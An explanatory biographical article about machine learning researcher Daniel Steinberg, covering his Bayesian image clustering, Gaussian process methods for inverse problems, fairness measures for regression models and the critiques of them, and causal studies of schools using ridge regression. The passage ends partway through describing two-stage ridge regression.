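# Daniel Steinberg: from Bayesian machine learning to Gradient Institute and CSIRO

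## Training in Sydney and Bayesian research at NICTA and Data61, to 2019

Daniel Steinberg is an Australian machine learning researcher who leads the Decisions and Statistical Learning team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Steinberg works mainly on probabilistic methods, which give a range of possible answers with a probability for each, rather than a single best guess. Applications have included seafloor photographs, soil maps, school surveys and proteins. In a CV from about 2022, Steinberg described the common thread as using machine learning to "infer latent phenomena", which means working out things that nobody can observe directly from things that can be observed. For example, a researcher can infer the layers of rock under a survey line from the time an echo takes to return.

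According to CSIRO, Steinberg completed degrees in mechatronic engineering (with first-class honours) and finance at the University of Sydney in 2008. From 2006 to 2010 Steinberg also worked for BioPower Systems, a renewable energy start-up, at first on the control system for a small tidal generator. Steinberg then did a doctorate at the university's Australian Centre for Field Robotics, supervised by Stefan Williams and co-supervised by Oscar Pizarro, finished it in July 2013 and joined NICTA that year.

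NICTA (National ICT Australia) was a research centre for information and communications technology that relied largely on federal funding. In 2015 it merged with CSIRO's digital research division to form Data61. The merger probably explains why Steinberg's record lists his employer as NICTA until 2016 and Data61 from 2016 to 2019. He then spent four years at the non-profit Gradient Institute before returning to CSIRO.

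### Sorting seafloor photographs without labels

An autonomous underwater vehicle (a robot submarine) can bring back tens of thousands of photographs of the seafloor. Labelling them takes a taxonomist who knows the region's species, so labels are expensive. In the doctoral thesis *An Unsupervised Approach to Modelling Visual Data* (2013), Steinberg set out to summarise such collections without labels, so that experts could go straight to the interesting parts and survey teams could decide where to sample next.

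Steinberg described an early version in *Clustering Images of the Seafloor* (2011). Software first reduces each image to a list of numbers for its colour, texture and three-dimensional relief, which can be measured because the vehicle carries stereo cameras. Each image is then a point in a many-dimensional space, with similar images close together. The model treats these points as draws from several overlapping clouds, each a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with its own centre and spread. Ordinarily the user has to choose the number of clouds in advance. Steinberg instead used a Dirichlet process, a prior assumption that allows any number of clouds but puts most of the weight on a few, so the model keeps an extra cloud only if the others fit some of the images badly.

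The unknowns here are the cloud each image belongs to, the shape of each cloud and its share of the images. Bayesian statistics describes them with a posterior, the probability distribution over the unknowns given the data. Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible, because even 10,000 images and six clouds allow 6^10,000 ways of assigning images to clouds. Variational inference instead approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. For mixtures of clouds, this family usually treats the memberships as independent of the shapes. A computer can then update the memberships with the shapes held fixed, update the shapes with the memberships held fixed, and repeat until little changes.

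On one survey of 10,000 images, this took a few seconds and produced 6 clusters, which Steinberg judged to correspond approximately to different habitats. The method groups images by how they look, so two habitats that look alike in photographs will be put in the same cluster.

Surveys come in batches, and so do holiday photographs. An album from a hiking trip holds many forests and perhaps a village or two, while one from a conference trip holds streets and people. Steinberg's next model shared one set of clusters across all the albums but gave each album its own proportions. The probability that an image in album j belongs to cluster k is then proportional to

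(share of cluster k in album j) × (how well the image fits cluster k).

Suppose a blurry green picture fits "forest" and "city park" equally well. If forests make up 60% of the hiking album and parks 5%, the odds are twelve to one for forest. In the conference album, the odds could easily favour city park. Steinberg tried the model on 10,300 images from 12 holiday albums. It found 23 clusters in less than a minute, and they were more self-consistent than those from models that ignored the albums.

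Steinberg, Pizarro and Williams (2013), in *Synergistic Clustering of Image and Segment Descriptors for Unsupervised Scene Understanding*, applied the same reasoning within each image. Their software cuts each photograph into segments, and the model clusters the segments into rough "objects" while it clusters whole images into scenes. The algorithm revises both groupings together, using each to improve the other. A patch of green and brown is more likely to be a tree if the scene looks like a forest, and an image that contains cows and grass is more likely to be a rural scene.

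Steinberg and colleagues measured the gain by scoring the clusters with normalised mutual information, which is 1 when clusters and human labels agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. On a standard set of sports photographs, the combined model scored 0.641, against 0.557 for a plain Dirichlet process model with the same type of whole-image features. After the researchers matched its clusters to the labels, its accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 72.9% for a classifier trained on labels with the same type of features and 78% for the best trained system in the comparison. Without training labels, the model came close to methods that used them, at least for scenes. It was weaker on objects, scoring 0.731 for images but 0.580 for segments on another collection, and the researchers conceded that finding objects is much harder.

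They also ran the model on 100,647 seafloor images from 12 dives, where treating each dive as its own album cut the running time considerably. Users don't have to choose the number of clusters, but they still influence it by setting a tuning parameter in the prior, as the conference poster by Steinberg and colleagues makes clear.

The method this work used to turn images into numerical features probably dated faster than the rest of it. The 2013 model used features learned by sparse coding and independent component analysis, two fairly simple methods that describe each patch of an image as a mixture of basic patterns. By 2017, researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States were sorting unlabelled seafloor images with a related kind of probabilistic model, but using features learned by a neural network. They reported better results than the leading methods of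 the time.

### Inverse problems and Gaussian processes

At NICTA, Steinberg joined a three-year project with geophysicists, physicists and ecologists, and began working on inverse problems. In an inverse problem, one has measurements and a "forward model", the rule that turns causes into measurements, and must recover the causes. *Extended and Unscented Gaussian Processes* (2014), which Steinberg wrote with Edwin Bonilla, then at the University of New South Wales, gives the example of a robot arm. Calculating where the hand will end up from the forces at the joints is straightforward, but finding the forces that will put the hand in a given place is harder. The paper was a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

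Often f is a whole curve, such as the forces over the course of a movement, so the prior has to be a distribution over curves. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and people use it to predict unknown values together with their uncertainty. The function's values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly any two values correlate, and the correlation is typically stronger when their inputs are closer together. After a few measurements, the plausible curves lie close together near the data and spread out away from it.

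If g is a straight line, a textbook formula gives the posterior. If g bends, there is generally no formula. Steinberg and Bonilla assumed that the posterior was roughly Gaussian, with mean m and covariance C, and looked for the values that maximise

F = E[log p(y | f)] − KL(approximate posterior ‖ prior).

The first part is the average fit to the measurements. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximation has moved from the prior. For the mean, the simpler of their two methods comes down to minimising

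½ (y − g(m))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − g(m)) + ½ (m − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (m − μ),

where Σ is the covariance of the noise, μ the prior mean and K the table of covariances from the kernel. The first term is the misfit. The second grows when m departs from μ in ways the kernel makes improbable, for instance by wiggling too fast. It is a case of regularisation, which means adding a penalty to a model's training objective, to keep the model simple or to enforce some other property. Without the penalty, a jagged curve that reproduced every bit of noise would count as the best answer.

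The average in F has no closed form when g is curved, so Steinberg and Bonilla replaced g near the current estimate with a straight line, solved that easier problem, updated the estimate and repeated the process with a new line. Their "extended" Gaussian process uses the tangent, so it needs the derivative of g. The "unscented" one evaluates g at three points for each measurement (the current mean and a point on either side, further out when the uncertainty is larger) and fits a line to the results by least squares. Because this method only needs the outputs of g, g can be somebody else's simulation code or have a jump where no derivative exists.

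The names "extended" and "unscented" come from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object such as a ship. The filter predicts the ship's position, then corrects the prediction with each noisy measurement. A quantity called the gain sets the size of the correction. Engineers had long used an extended version of the filter, which uses tangents, and an unscented version, which uses sample points. Steinberg and Bonilla showed that one full update of their extended method is exactly one step of the iterated extended Kalman filter. The match for their unscented method is looser than their abstract suggests, because the corresponding iterated filter only approximates their update and one term differs.

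They demonstrated the unscented method with the function g(f) = 2 × sign(f) + f³, where sign(f) is −1 for negative numbers and +1 for positive ones. The output jumps from about −2 to about +2 as f crosses zero. A tangent cannot capture this jump because it does not exist at zero, and at f = 0.1 its slope is 3f² = 0.03, as though the output hardly depended on f.

An invented example shows how the three points are used. It has one measurement, y = 3, with noise variance 0.04, and a prior for f with mean 0 and variance 2/3. With the setting that weights the points equally, they fall at −1, 0 and 1, where g equals −3, 0 and 3, so the best line through them has slope 3. The gain is (2/3 × 3) / (0.04 + 3² × 2/3), or about 0.331, and multiplying it by the measurement gives a new estimate of 0.993. This is slightly below 1, the value that reproduces the measurement exactly, because the prior pulls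 the estimate towards zero. The variance drops from 0.67 to about 0.004, so on the next pass the three points sit close together around 0.993 and the line follows the curve there.

The tangent method has been proven to converge under certain conditions, but the unscented method has no convergence proof. In the paper's run with the sign function, the safeguard against divergence stopped the search, although the estimate had improved by then.

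For a fuller test, Steinberg and Bonilla generated random curves, passed them through known functions, added noise, and trained each method on 200 points at a time. They compared the results with those of a variational method that Manfred Opper and Cédric Archambeau published in 2009. The table gives the error in recovering the hidden curve on the other 800 points, scaled so that always guessing the average would score roughly 1.

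| Forward model g(f) | Unscented | Extended | Opper and Archambeau |
|---|---|---|---|
| f³ + f² + f | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| exp(f) | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| sin(f) | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| tanh(2f) | 0.157 | 0.187 | 0.160 |

The first two columns show that doing without the derivative made the results almost no worse. With tanh it even seems to have helped, perhaps because tanh flattens out and a tangent on the flat part carries little information. The case for the new methods is weaker on uncertainty. On the cubic function, the score for how well the predicted spread matched the truth was better on average than Opper and Archambeau's, but it varied far more between runs (a standard deviation of 1.73, against 0.04).

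Steinberg and Bonilla also tested the methods on telling handwritten 3s from 5s. The unscented method got 1.94% wrong, the extended one 2.20% and a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, 2.33%. They found it surprising that a general-purpose method beat purpose-built classifiers. But the usual test set for this task has 773 images, so the difference between the unscented method and the support vector machine would be three mistakes (15 versus 18).

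In the conference's published reviews of *Extended and Unscented Gaussian Processes*, one reviewer liked the connection to Kalman filters but pointed out that the paper gave no details to support its claim that the methods would also work where measurements cannot be treated one at a time. Bonilla, Steinberg and Alistair Reid partly addressed this in 2016 with a version that handles several outputs at once. It also approximates the kernel with a set of random functions, which avoids the slow matrix inversion and makes large datasets practical. Steinberg has shown that it can recover rock layers from seismic reflection times.

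### Maps, software and a forecast about jobs

At Data61, Steinberg usually worked on predicting what was in the ground. By Steinberg's own account, the projects included predicting the concentration of elements and the depth of the sediment covering older rock, with Geoscience Australia and CSIRO's minerals researchers, and making high-resolution national soil maps with CSIRO's agriculture researchers. The method was much the same each time. A model learned how field measurements from a limited number of points related to satellite and geophysical data covering the whole country, then predicted values for the rest of the map, with an uncertainty for every cell. Little of this work appeared in journals, though Steinberg's *Select Publications* lists a 2018 conference abstract on geochemical and surface models. The more lasting product was open-source software. Revrand (2016) fits Bayesian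 linear models that approximate Gaussian processes with far less computation, Aboleth (2017) is for building neural networks with uncertainty in their weights, and Landshark (2018) trains models on map data too large to fit in a computer's memory. Around 2022, Aboleth had 127 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and Landshark had 9, so Landshark seems to have had few users.

Steinberg also co-wrote, with four others, a chapter on employment, an unusual subject among these works, for the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy research organisation. In the chapter, part of *Australia's future workforce?*, Durrant-Whyte, McCalman and colleagues (2015) estimated that 40% of Australian jobs had a high probability (0.7 or more) of being susceptible to automation within 10 to 15 years. They took the probabilities that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had given to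 American occupations, which were based initially on subjective judgements about where technology was heading, matched them to Australian job codes and weighted them by employment. They added a map by local government area, on which mining regions stood out. A few months later, Edmonds and Bradley (2015) put the figure at 44% in *Mechanical boon*, written for the federal government, but they too relied on the Oxford paper, so their similar result adds little support. CEDA's announcement of the chapter, *More than five million Aussie jobs gone in 10 to 15 years* (2015), overstated the finding, because a job can be susceptible to automation for years while an employer goes on paying someone to do it.

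The forecast covers 2025 to 2030, and nothing like a loss of 40% has happened so far. The federal employment department looked for effects of generative AI in *The AI and employment in Australia report* (DEWR, 2026). Information Age's *AI not causing mass layoffs in Australia says govt* (2026) gives the main figures. In the period after ChatGPT's launch, up to February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed jobs and 9.5% in the least exposed. At the Reserve Bank of Australia, Major's *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (2026) also found little evidence of material disruption, but tentative signs of weakness in exposed occupations, especially among the young. Conditions may be worsening. The Treasury expects the effects to accelerate, according to Grattan's *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (2026). After poor job figures in November, MacroBusiness's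 *Is the RBA or AI killing the jobs market?* (2026) described youth unemployment as heading quickly back to its pre-COVID level, though an ordinary downturn would also cause that.

None of these studies uses the 2015 list of occupations, so they test the forecast only indirectly, but they do cast doubt on part of its ranking. Durrant-Whyte and colleagues expected administrative work to be among the most susceptible and technical and creative work among the least. Major's most exposed group includes clerical and administrative workers, as the forecast would suggest, but also software developers.

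## Gradient Institute and the measurement of fairness in regression models

In 2019 Steinberg left Data61 for Gradient Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Sydney that studies how to build and govern AI systems responsibly. The insurer IAG, Data61 and the University of Sydney had announced its creation on 13 December 2018. According to the University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018), Bill Simpson-Young moved from Data61 to become chief executive, and Tiberio Caetano, who had co-founded an IAG subsidiary, became chief scientist. Caetano had also led machine learning research at NICTA, according to Gradient Institute's *Tiberio Caetano*. IAG hoped to be an early user of the institute's tools and, according to Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report*, has supported it with grants since. The institute's work is relevant to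 IAG because an insurer sets a price for every customer, and Steinberg's fairness research was about predictions of that kind.

CSIRO lists Steinberg's title at the institute as Principal Researcher. He taught algorithmic fairness there from 2019 to 2022, and gave invited talks to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in 2020 and to Jobs and Skills Australia, the federal workforce agency, in 2022.

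Steinberg had already worked with many of the colleagues at the institute. Steinberg had written the 2015 chapter on automation with Lachlan McCalman, Simon O'Callaghan and Alistair Reid, and worked on fairness with all three at the institute. McCalman had led a group at Data61 whose projects included choosing whom to audit. *Lachlan McCalman*, a profile published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the group's concern with the ethics of AI to that work.

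Steinberg seems to have made few public statements on AI ethics, and they concern fairness. On a web page titled *Algorithmic Fairness*, Steinberg wrote that it is hard to express ideas such as equity in a form that a computer can infer from data, and to decide how to balance fairness against accuracy. Gradient Institute has campaigned on AI safety since July 2023, but that campaign represents the institute's views, and Steinberg left that year.

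### Three criteria

Regression models predict a number, such as a price or a test score, rather than a category. Most research on algorithmic fairness had dealt with categories, such as accepting or rejecting a loan application. In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) set out to measure the fairness of regression models by three criteria that were already standard for categories. Each criterion concerns how a model treats people who differ in a protected attribute A, such as race, sex or age. S is the model's score or prediction, and Y is the actual outcome.

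- Independence: S does not depend on A. Men and women get the same range of scores, in the same proportions.
- Separation: S does not depend on A among people with the same Y. Men and women who turn out alike get the same range of scores.
- Sufficiency: Y does not depend on A among people with the same S. A given score means the same thing for a man as for a woman.

For yes/no decisions, these criteria can be checked by counting. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A bank that predicts repayment perfectly lends to exactly those 100 people. This satisfies separation, because everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does, and sufficiency, because every borrower repays. It violates independence, because the bank accepts 60% of men and 40% of women. If the bank instead lends to the safest 50 applicants of each sex, it satisfies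 independence but violates the other two criteria. Only 50 of the 60 men who would repay get loans, while all 40 women who would repay do, along with 10 women who will default.

Fairness in a regression model can't be measured by counting how often each prediction occurs in each group. If a model predicts that a customer will cost an insurer $1,243, there may be no other customer with that prediction, so there is no rate to compare. Comparing the groups would instead require estimating the probability density of predictions for each group, and separation would require a density for each group at every possible true cost. Some researchers had sorted the predictions into bands, and others had compared only the groups' averages, which is much easier but ignores any difference in spread.

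### Guessing the group from the score

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan avoided estimating the curves by turning the question round. For two groups, labelled 1 and 0, independence holds if the ratio P(S | A=1) / P(S | A=0) equals 1 for every score. Bayes' rule gives

P(S | A=1) = P(A=1 | S) × P(S) / P(A=1),

and the same for group 0. When one formula is divided by the other, P(S) cancels, leaving

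P(S | A=1) / P(S | A=0) = [P(A=1 | S) / P(A=0 | S)] × [P(A=0) / P(A=1)].

The left side compares two densities. The right side contains only the probabilities of belonging to each group, which a probabilistic classifier (a model that estimates the probability of each category) can supply. So one trains a second model to predict people's group from their scores. If it can do no better than the groups' overall shares, the scores satisfy independence.

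The method measures separation and sufficiency in much the same way. For separation, it compares a classifier that uses both the score and the actual outcome with one that uses only the outcome, to see how much the score improves the guess. For sufficiency, it compares the first classifier with one that uses only the score. The method treats the regression model as a black box, so it can test any model whose predictions are available.

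There are two ways to sum up the result. One is to average the density ratio over everybody, with 1 as the value for a fair model. The other is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For independence, the estimate is

I(S; A) ≈ average of log [ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / share of group aᵢ],

where aᵢ is person i's true group and ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to it. Dividing by the uncertainty about A before anyone sees the scores gives a normalised value between 0 (the scores reveal nothing about the group) and 1 (they reveal it completely).

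For example, take two equal groups and a classifier that gives the true group a probability of 0.8 for 8 people in 10 and 0.2 for the other 2. The mutual information is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The initial uncertainty is log 2, or about 0.69, so the normalised value is about 0.28. The density ratio is 4 for anyone whom the classifier places in group 1 with probability 0.8, and ¼ for anyone whom it places there with probability 0.2. If half the people fall on each side, the average ratio is about 2.1.

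Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan tested the measures on four simulated populations. In one, the groups differed only in the variance of their scores. Comparing average scores would show no disparity, but the normalised mutual information was 0.082 for independence, 0.324 for separation and 0.258 for sufficiency.

A difference in spread can do harm. If an insurer charges every man exactly what he costs but overcharges half of the women by $200 and undercharges the other half by $200, the average premium is right for both sexes, yet half of the women pay too much. If costs vary by thousands of dollars, it is hard to infer a customer's sex from the premium alone, so the value for independence is low. Anyone who also knows the true cost can tell the sexes apart every time, so the value for separation is 1.

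Mutual information also shows why a model can rarely meet all three criteria. The score and the outcome together reveal a certain amount about the group, and one can add it up in either order:

I(S; A) + I(Y; A | S) = I(Y; A) + I(S; A | Y).

The terms on the left measure violations of independence and sufficiency. On the right, I(Y; A) measures the difference in actual outcomes between the groups, and the last term measures violations of separation. If actual outcomes differ, the right side is above zero, so independence and sufficiency cannot both hold. In the simulation with unequal variances, actual outcomes did not differ between the groups, so the violation of separation was the largest because it equalled the sum of the other two before normalising.

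### Making a model fairer during training

Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, a preprint that followed within weeks, used the measure to change a model as well as to judge it. They added a fairness penalty to the training objective, another case of regularisation. For independence, training minimises

prediction error + λ × (size of the model's weights) + γ × average of log ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

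The last term is highest when the classifier predicts people's groups confidently and correctly. Training therefore pushes the model towards predictions that reveal less about a person's group, and a larger γ sacrifices more accuracy to achieve this. For separation, the classifier also takes the true outcome as an input.

The difficulty is that the predictions change at every step of training, so the classifier has to be trained afresh each time. Logistic regression, the usual choice, needs its own step-by-step search, which would mean running one search inside another. Steinberg and colleagues used a least-squares classifier instead. It codes membership of each group as 1 or 0 and fits those numbers directly, and the best weights come from a single formula:

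W = (ΦᵀΦ + κI)⁻¹ ΦᵀT.

Φ holds each person's inputs, T holds the 1s and 0s, I is the identity matrix and κ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. The raw results can fall below 0, so a further step makes them positive and rescales them to add up to 1. In an appendix, the researchers compared this shortcut with full logistic regression on the same inputs and found that it gave equivalent results and was considerably faster.

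They tested the method on two American datasets, with race as the protected attribute in both. With the first, they predicted violent crime in 1,994 communities from up to 128 features, comparing majority-Black communities with the rest. With the second, they predicted the grades of 5,000 law students. They compared their method with two fairness penalties that Richard Berk and colleagues had proposed in 2017. The models were otherwise identical, so any difference in results came from the penalties.

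On the crime data, the new penalty removed the most unfairness for a given loss of accuracy, as long as its classifier could use squares and products of its inputs. One of Berk's penalties came close at some settings but could not fully satisfy either independence or separation at any setting, which is unsurprising because Berk's team had designed it for a somewhat different goal. A version of the new penalty with a linear classifier did badly on the crime data, though it mostly worked on the law student data. A linear classifier can only learn that higher scores make a person more or less likely to belong to a group, so it cannot detect that one group's scores are more spread out than the other's.

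The new penalty's clearest advantage was speed. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of people in the data, while that of Berk's penalties grows with the square of that number.

Steinberg and colleagues left sufficiency out of the results because the ordinary linear models already satisfied it. This is probably common. A linear model that uses race as an input and is trained only for accuracy will make errors that average roughly zero within each racial group, so a given prediction tends to mean much the same for everyone. But this omission means that in the preprint they tested the penalty on only two of the three criteria it was designed for.

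The researchers also checked the fast estimate of mutual information in 100 simulated scenarios where they could calculate the true value very precisely. They judged the estimate reasonable, though less accurate than the slowest methods.

A year later, *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) proposed an alternative to the 2020 method. It penalises the weights that a model gives to protected attributes until those attributes account for no more than a chosen share of the variation in the model's predictions. Scutari and colleagues compared the two methods on data about Florida offenders, Americans' incomes and law students' grades, using their own implementation of the 2020 method because Steinberg and colleagues had not published one. For the same level of fairness, the ridge penalty gave more accurate predictions on all three datasets whenever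 the permitted share was below 10%, and Scutari and colleagues concluded that it would also be more accurate above 10%.

The comparison favours the ridge penalty in one respect, because Scutari and colleagues defined the level of fairness by the share of variation, the quantity their own method controls. The mutual information penalty also works against differences in spread, which this measure does not capture. They compared the methods on independence alone, so the result does not show how the methods perform on separation. Still, for someone who wants an ordinary linear model to satisfy independence, the ridge penalty is simpler and seems to reduce accuracy less.

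### Do the measures agree with each other?

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), researchers in Saudi Arabia and Texas, raised a more serious challenge in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*. They tested whether different measures of the same criterion rank models in the same order. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets: the law students, the communities and a set of about 1,300 medical insurance costs, with gender as the protected attribute. They then scored every model with Steinberg's density ratio and three other measures of independence, and calculated rank correlations between the measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order, 0 that the orders are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite.

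On the law student data, the density ratio agreed closely with the other three measures, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.97. The correlations were 0.71 to 0.83 on the communities data and only 0.22 to 0.44 on the insurance cost data. For separation, the correlations with the one alternative measure were 0.86, 0.64 and −0.17 on the three datasets, in the same order. Almajed and colleagues left the reasons to later work. Gender may hardly affect the insurance predictions, in which case all 22 models would be nearly fair and their order would be mostly noise. But two of the other measures still had a correlation of 0.90 on the same data, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

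The team's second study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025), used the same 22 models and three datasets but changed the classifier inside Steinberg's measure. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings for independence matched those from plain logistic regression.

| Classifier | Law students | Communities | Insurance |
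|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression with a lasso penalty | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Kernel logistic regression, Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Kernel logistic regression, polynomial | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |

The agreement in the top two rows means little, because with a single input the three classifiers are almost the same model. The kernel versions, which can learn curved relationships, often ranked the models in a completely different order. A company choosing the fairest of several models could therefore get a different answer by changing a technical setting.

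The polynomial results need caution. Elsewhere in the same paper, the correlations for the same pair of classifiers and criterion are 0.04, −0.65 and 0.23. For separation on the communities data, the paper gives −0.07 in one place and 0.69 in another. The polynomial classifier may be unstable.

Almajed and colleagues found that extreme probabilities were part of the cause. If a classifier raises its estimate for one person from 0.999 to 0.9999, that person's density ratio goes from 999 to 9,999, and a few such people can dominate the average. For one model of the crime data, 112 communities had probabilities above 0.999, and the average ratio was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 lowered the average to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 lowered it to 0.94, close to the value for a perfectly fair model.

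They also generated 40 artificial datasets in which the two groups moved steadily further apart. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking when the groups overlapped heavily, but only 0.66 when they barely overlapped. Plain logistic regression still reached 0.96, but the artificial groups had equal spreads, which suits it perfectly. Capping probabilities at 0.99 restored most of the agreement on the artificial data. On the real data it sometimes helped, often changed nothing and in one case made the results worse, so extreme probabilities cannot be the only cause.

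Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan had anticipated some of this in 2020, when they warned that the results were sensitive to the classifier and found mutual information more robust than the ratios. Both critical studies tested the ratios but not mutual information. The logarithm in mutual information ought to make a large difference. With two equal groups, the change from 0.999 to 0.9999 moves a correctly classified person's contribution only from 0.692 to 0.693. If the classifier is wrong about that person, the contribution falls from −6.2 to −8.5, a bigger change, but still tiny next to a jump of 9,000.

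This answers only part of the criticism. If a classifier cannot detect a difference between the groups, no summary will reveal it, and under the independence criterion a weak classifier will tend to make a model look fairer than it is. Ranking the 22 models again by mutual information would show how much of the disagreement remains. Almajed and colleagues point out that dalex, a package for explaining and checking models, also relies on density ratios, so the criticism applies to software in use.

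### Advising banks in Singapore

Even with a reliable measure, someone must choose which fairness criterion to apply. Gradient Institute faced that choice when the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published principles for the use of AI in finance. Gradient Institute's *Fairness assessment framework for AI systems in finance* says the principles gave no guidance on which fairness measure to use, if any. The regulator brought together more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms to work out how to apply the principles, and the institute helped to write the method for assessing fairness. The team tested the method on a credit-scoring system and a marketing system in use at two large banks. In March 2021, McCalman and Steinberg presented it with colleagues from the firm Element AI at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing. Gradient Institute's *Using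 harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance* describes it as one of the first such methods that a major regulator adopted as guidance.

In *Assessing AI Fairness in Finance*, McCalman, Steinberg and colleagues (2022) argue that a bank must state what fairness means for each of its systems and show evidence that the system meets that standard. The bank should derive the standard from the harms and benefits the system creates for customers and society, and put more effort into assessing riskier systems. Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022) summarises this reasoning.

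This approach suits the mathematics, since no formula can determine which of several conflicting criteria to use, but it also gives the bank a good deal of freedom. The linear models in Steinberg's experiments satisfied sufficiency without any correction, so a bank that chose sufficiency might not have to change anything. The bank must justify its choice by the harms and benefits, which should make it harder to avoid changes this way, but probably only if someone outside the bank examines the justification.

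## Causal studies of schools with machine learning

Besides fairness, Steinberg's other main line of work at Gradient Institute was the study of causes. Steinberg and Finn Lattimore, a colleague there, used machine learning to estimate what affects pupils' results at school.

In *Machine learning as a tool for evidence-based policy*, Steinberg and Lattimore explained confounding with an example from schools. Pupils with inexperienced teachers tend to get lower test scores, but inexperience may not be the cause. Junior teachers have less choice about where they work and often start in disadvantaged areas, where pupils tend to score lower anyway. Disadvantage is then a confounder, a common cause of a supposed cause and its outcome, which can make the two correlate even if neither affects the other.

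Assigning teachers to pupils at random would settle the matter, but it would be expensive and controversial. The alternative is observational data, which people collect without running an experiment. The analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Here one arrow runs from disadvantage to teacher experience and another from disadvantage to test scores. The arrow in question runs from experience to scores. The analyst has to get these arrows from outside the data, in this case from an interview with a teacher and from education research. The simplest model that fits the graph is

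Y = αZ + βX + ε,

where Y is a pupil's score, Z the teacher's years of experience, X the pupil's background and ε unrelated noise. The causal effect is α, the number of points that one more year of experience adds for pupils of the same background.

Suppose teachers average 12 years' experience in advantaged schools, where pupils average 560 points, and 4 years in disadvantaged schools, where pupils average 500. Comparing the two types of school gives a difference of 7.5 points per year of teacher experience. If pupils within each type score only 1 point higher for each year of their teachers' experience, then experience accounts for 8 of the 60 points and background for the other 52.

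This reading of α depends on strong assumptions. X must include every confounder. If good principals attract experienced teachers and also raise scores, a model that omits principal quality will count the principals' effect as part of the teachers'. The equation must also have the right shape, which it won't if the first three years of experience matter a lot and the next twenty hardly at all. Finally, comparison requires some disadvantaged pupils with experienced teachers and some advantaged pupils with inexperienced ones.

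Steinberg and Lattimore argued that machine learning helps with the first two assumptions. Their argument is stronger for the shape of the equation, because methods such as decision trees can learn curved relationships that an analyst would otherwise have to specify. Machine learning also makes it easier to include many confounders, but it can't adjust for any that nobody measured.

### Accepting some bias to reduce error

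Long lists of confounders usually overlap. Income, education and health are all partial measures of disadvantage, and each new one adds less information than the last. Ordinary least squares, the classical form of regression, is unbiased under the assumptions above, meaning that its estimates would average out at the truth over many repeated samples. But a researcher has only one sample, and the estimate from it may be far off. The expected squared error of any method is

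bias² + variance.

For example, if the true effect is 0.2, an unbiased method whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10 has an expected squared error of 0.01. A method whose estimates average 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.05, has an expected squared error of 0.03² + 0.05² = 0.0034, about a third as much.

Ridge regression makes this trade through regularisation, which keeps the coefficients small, as it does in the least-squares classifier from Steinberg's fairness work. Analysts used to select a few important confounders instead. Steinberg and Lattimore objected that the discarded variables may still confound the result, and that discarding them can make the estimate look more certain than it is.

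They tested the argument on simulated data for 500 people, with a true effect of 0.2 and between 50 and 300 confounders. They generated the confounders from a small set of underlying factors, which made them highly correlated. As the number of confounders rose, least squares became worse at predicting outcomes for new people, while the regularised methods still predicted well. Least squares also tended to estimate the causal effect less accurately than the regularised methods, even though it is unbiased.

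The post attributes this to overlap, but the number of confounders rose at the same time, and for α the number matters more. Least squares estimates α from the part of the treatment that the confounders cannot reproduce, and 300 confounders will reproduce much of the treatment for 500 people by chance alone. Going from 50 confounders to 300 reduces the remaining independent information from about 450 people's worth to about 200, which makes the standard error roughly 1.5 times as large. Overlap allows regularisation to help, because a penalised model can ignore most of the redundant information without losing much. The argument therefore applies mainly to studies with few people per confounder.

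### Two-stage ridge regression

Regularisation can also bring confounding back, as Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016) showed in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*. A penalty on the confounders' coefficients makes them too small, and the model can still fit the data well by attributing the confounders' effects to the treatment.

Suppose that teacher experience Z and pupils' advantage X each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that Y = 0.2Z + 0.5X plus noise. If a penalty halves the coefficient of X to 0.25, the best-fitting coefficient of Z becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, twice the true effect. Ordinary ridge regression also penalises α, the coefficient of Z, which lowers the estimate, so it is hard to know in advance whether the result will be too high or too low.

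Two-stage ridge regression avoids most of this bias:

1. Predict the treatment from the confounders, Z = Xδ + ν, with a penalty on δ. Keep the residual R = Z − Xδ, the part of the treatment that the confounders do not explain.
2. Fit Y = αR + Xγ + ε, with a penalty on γ but none on α.

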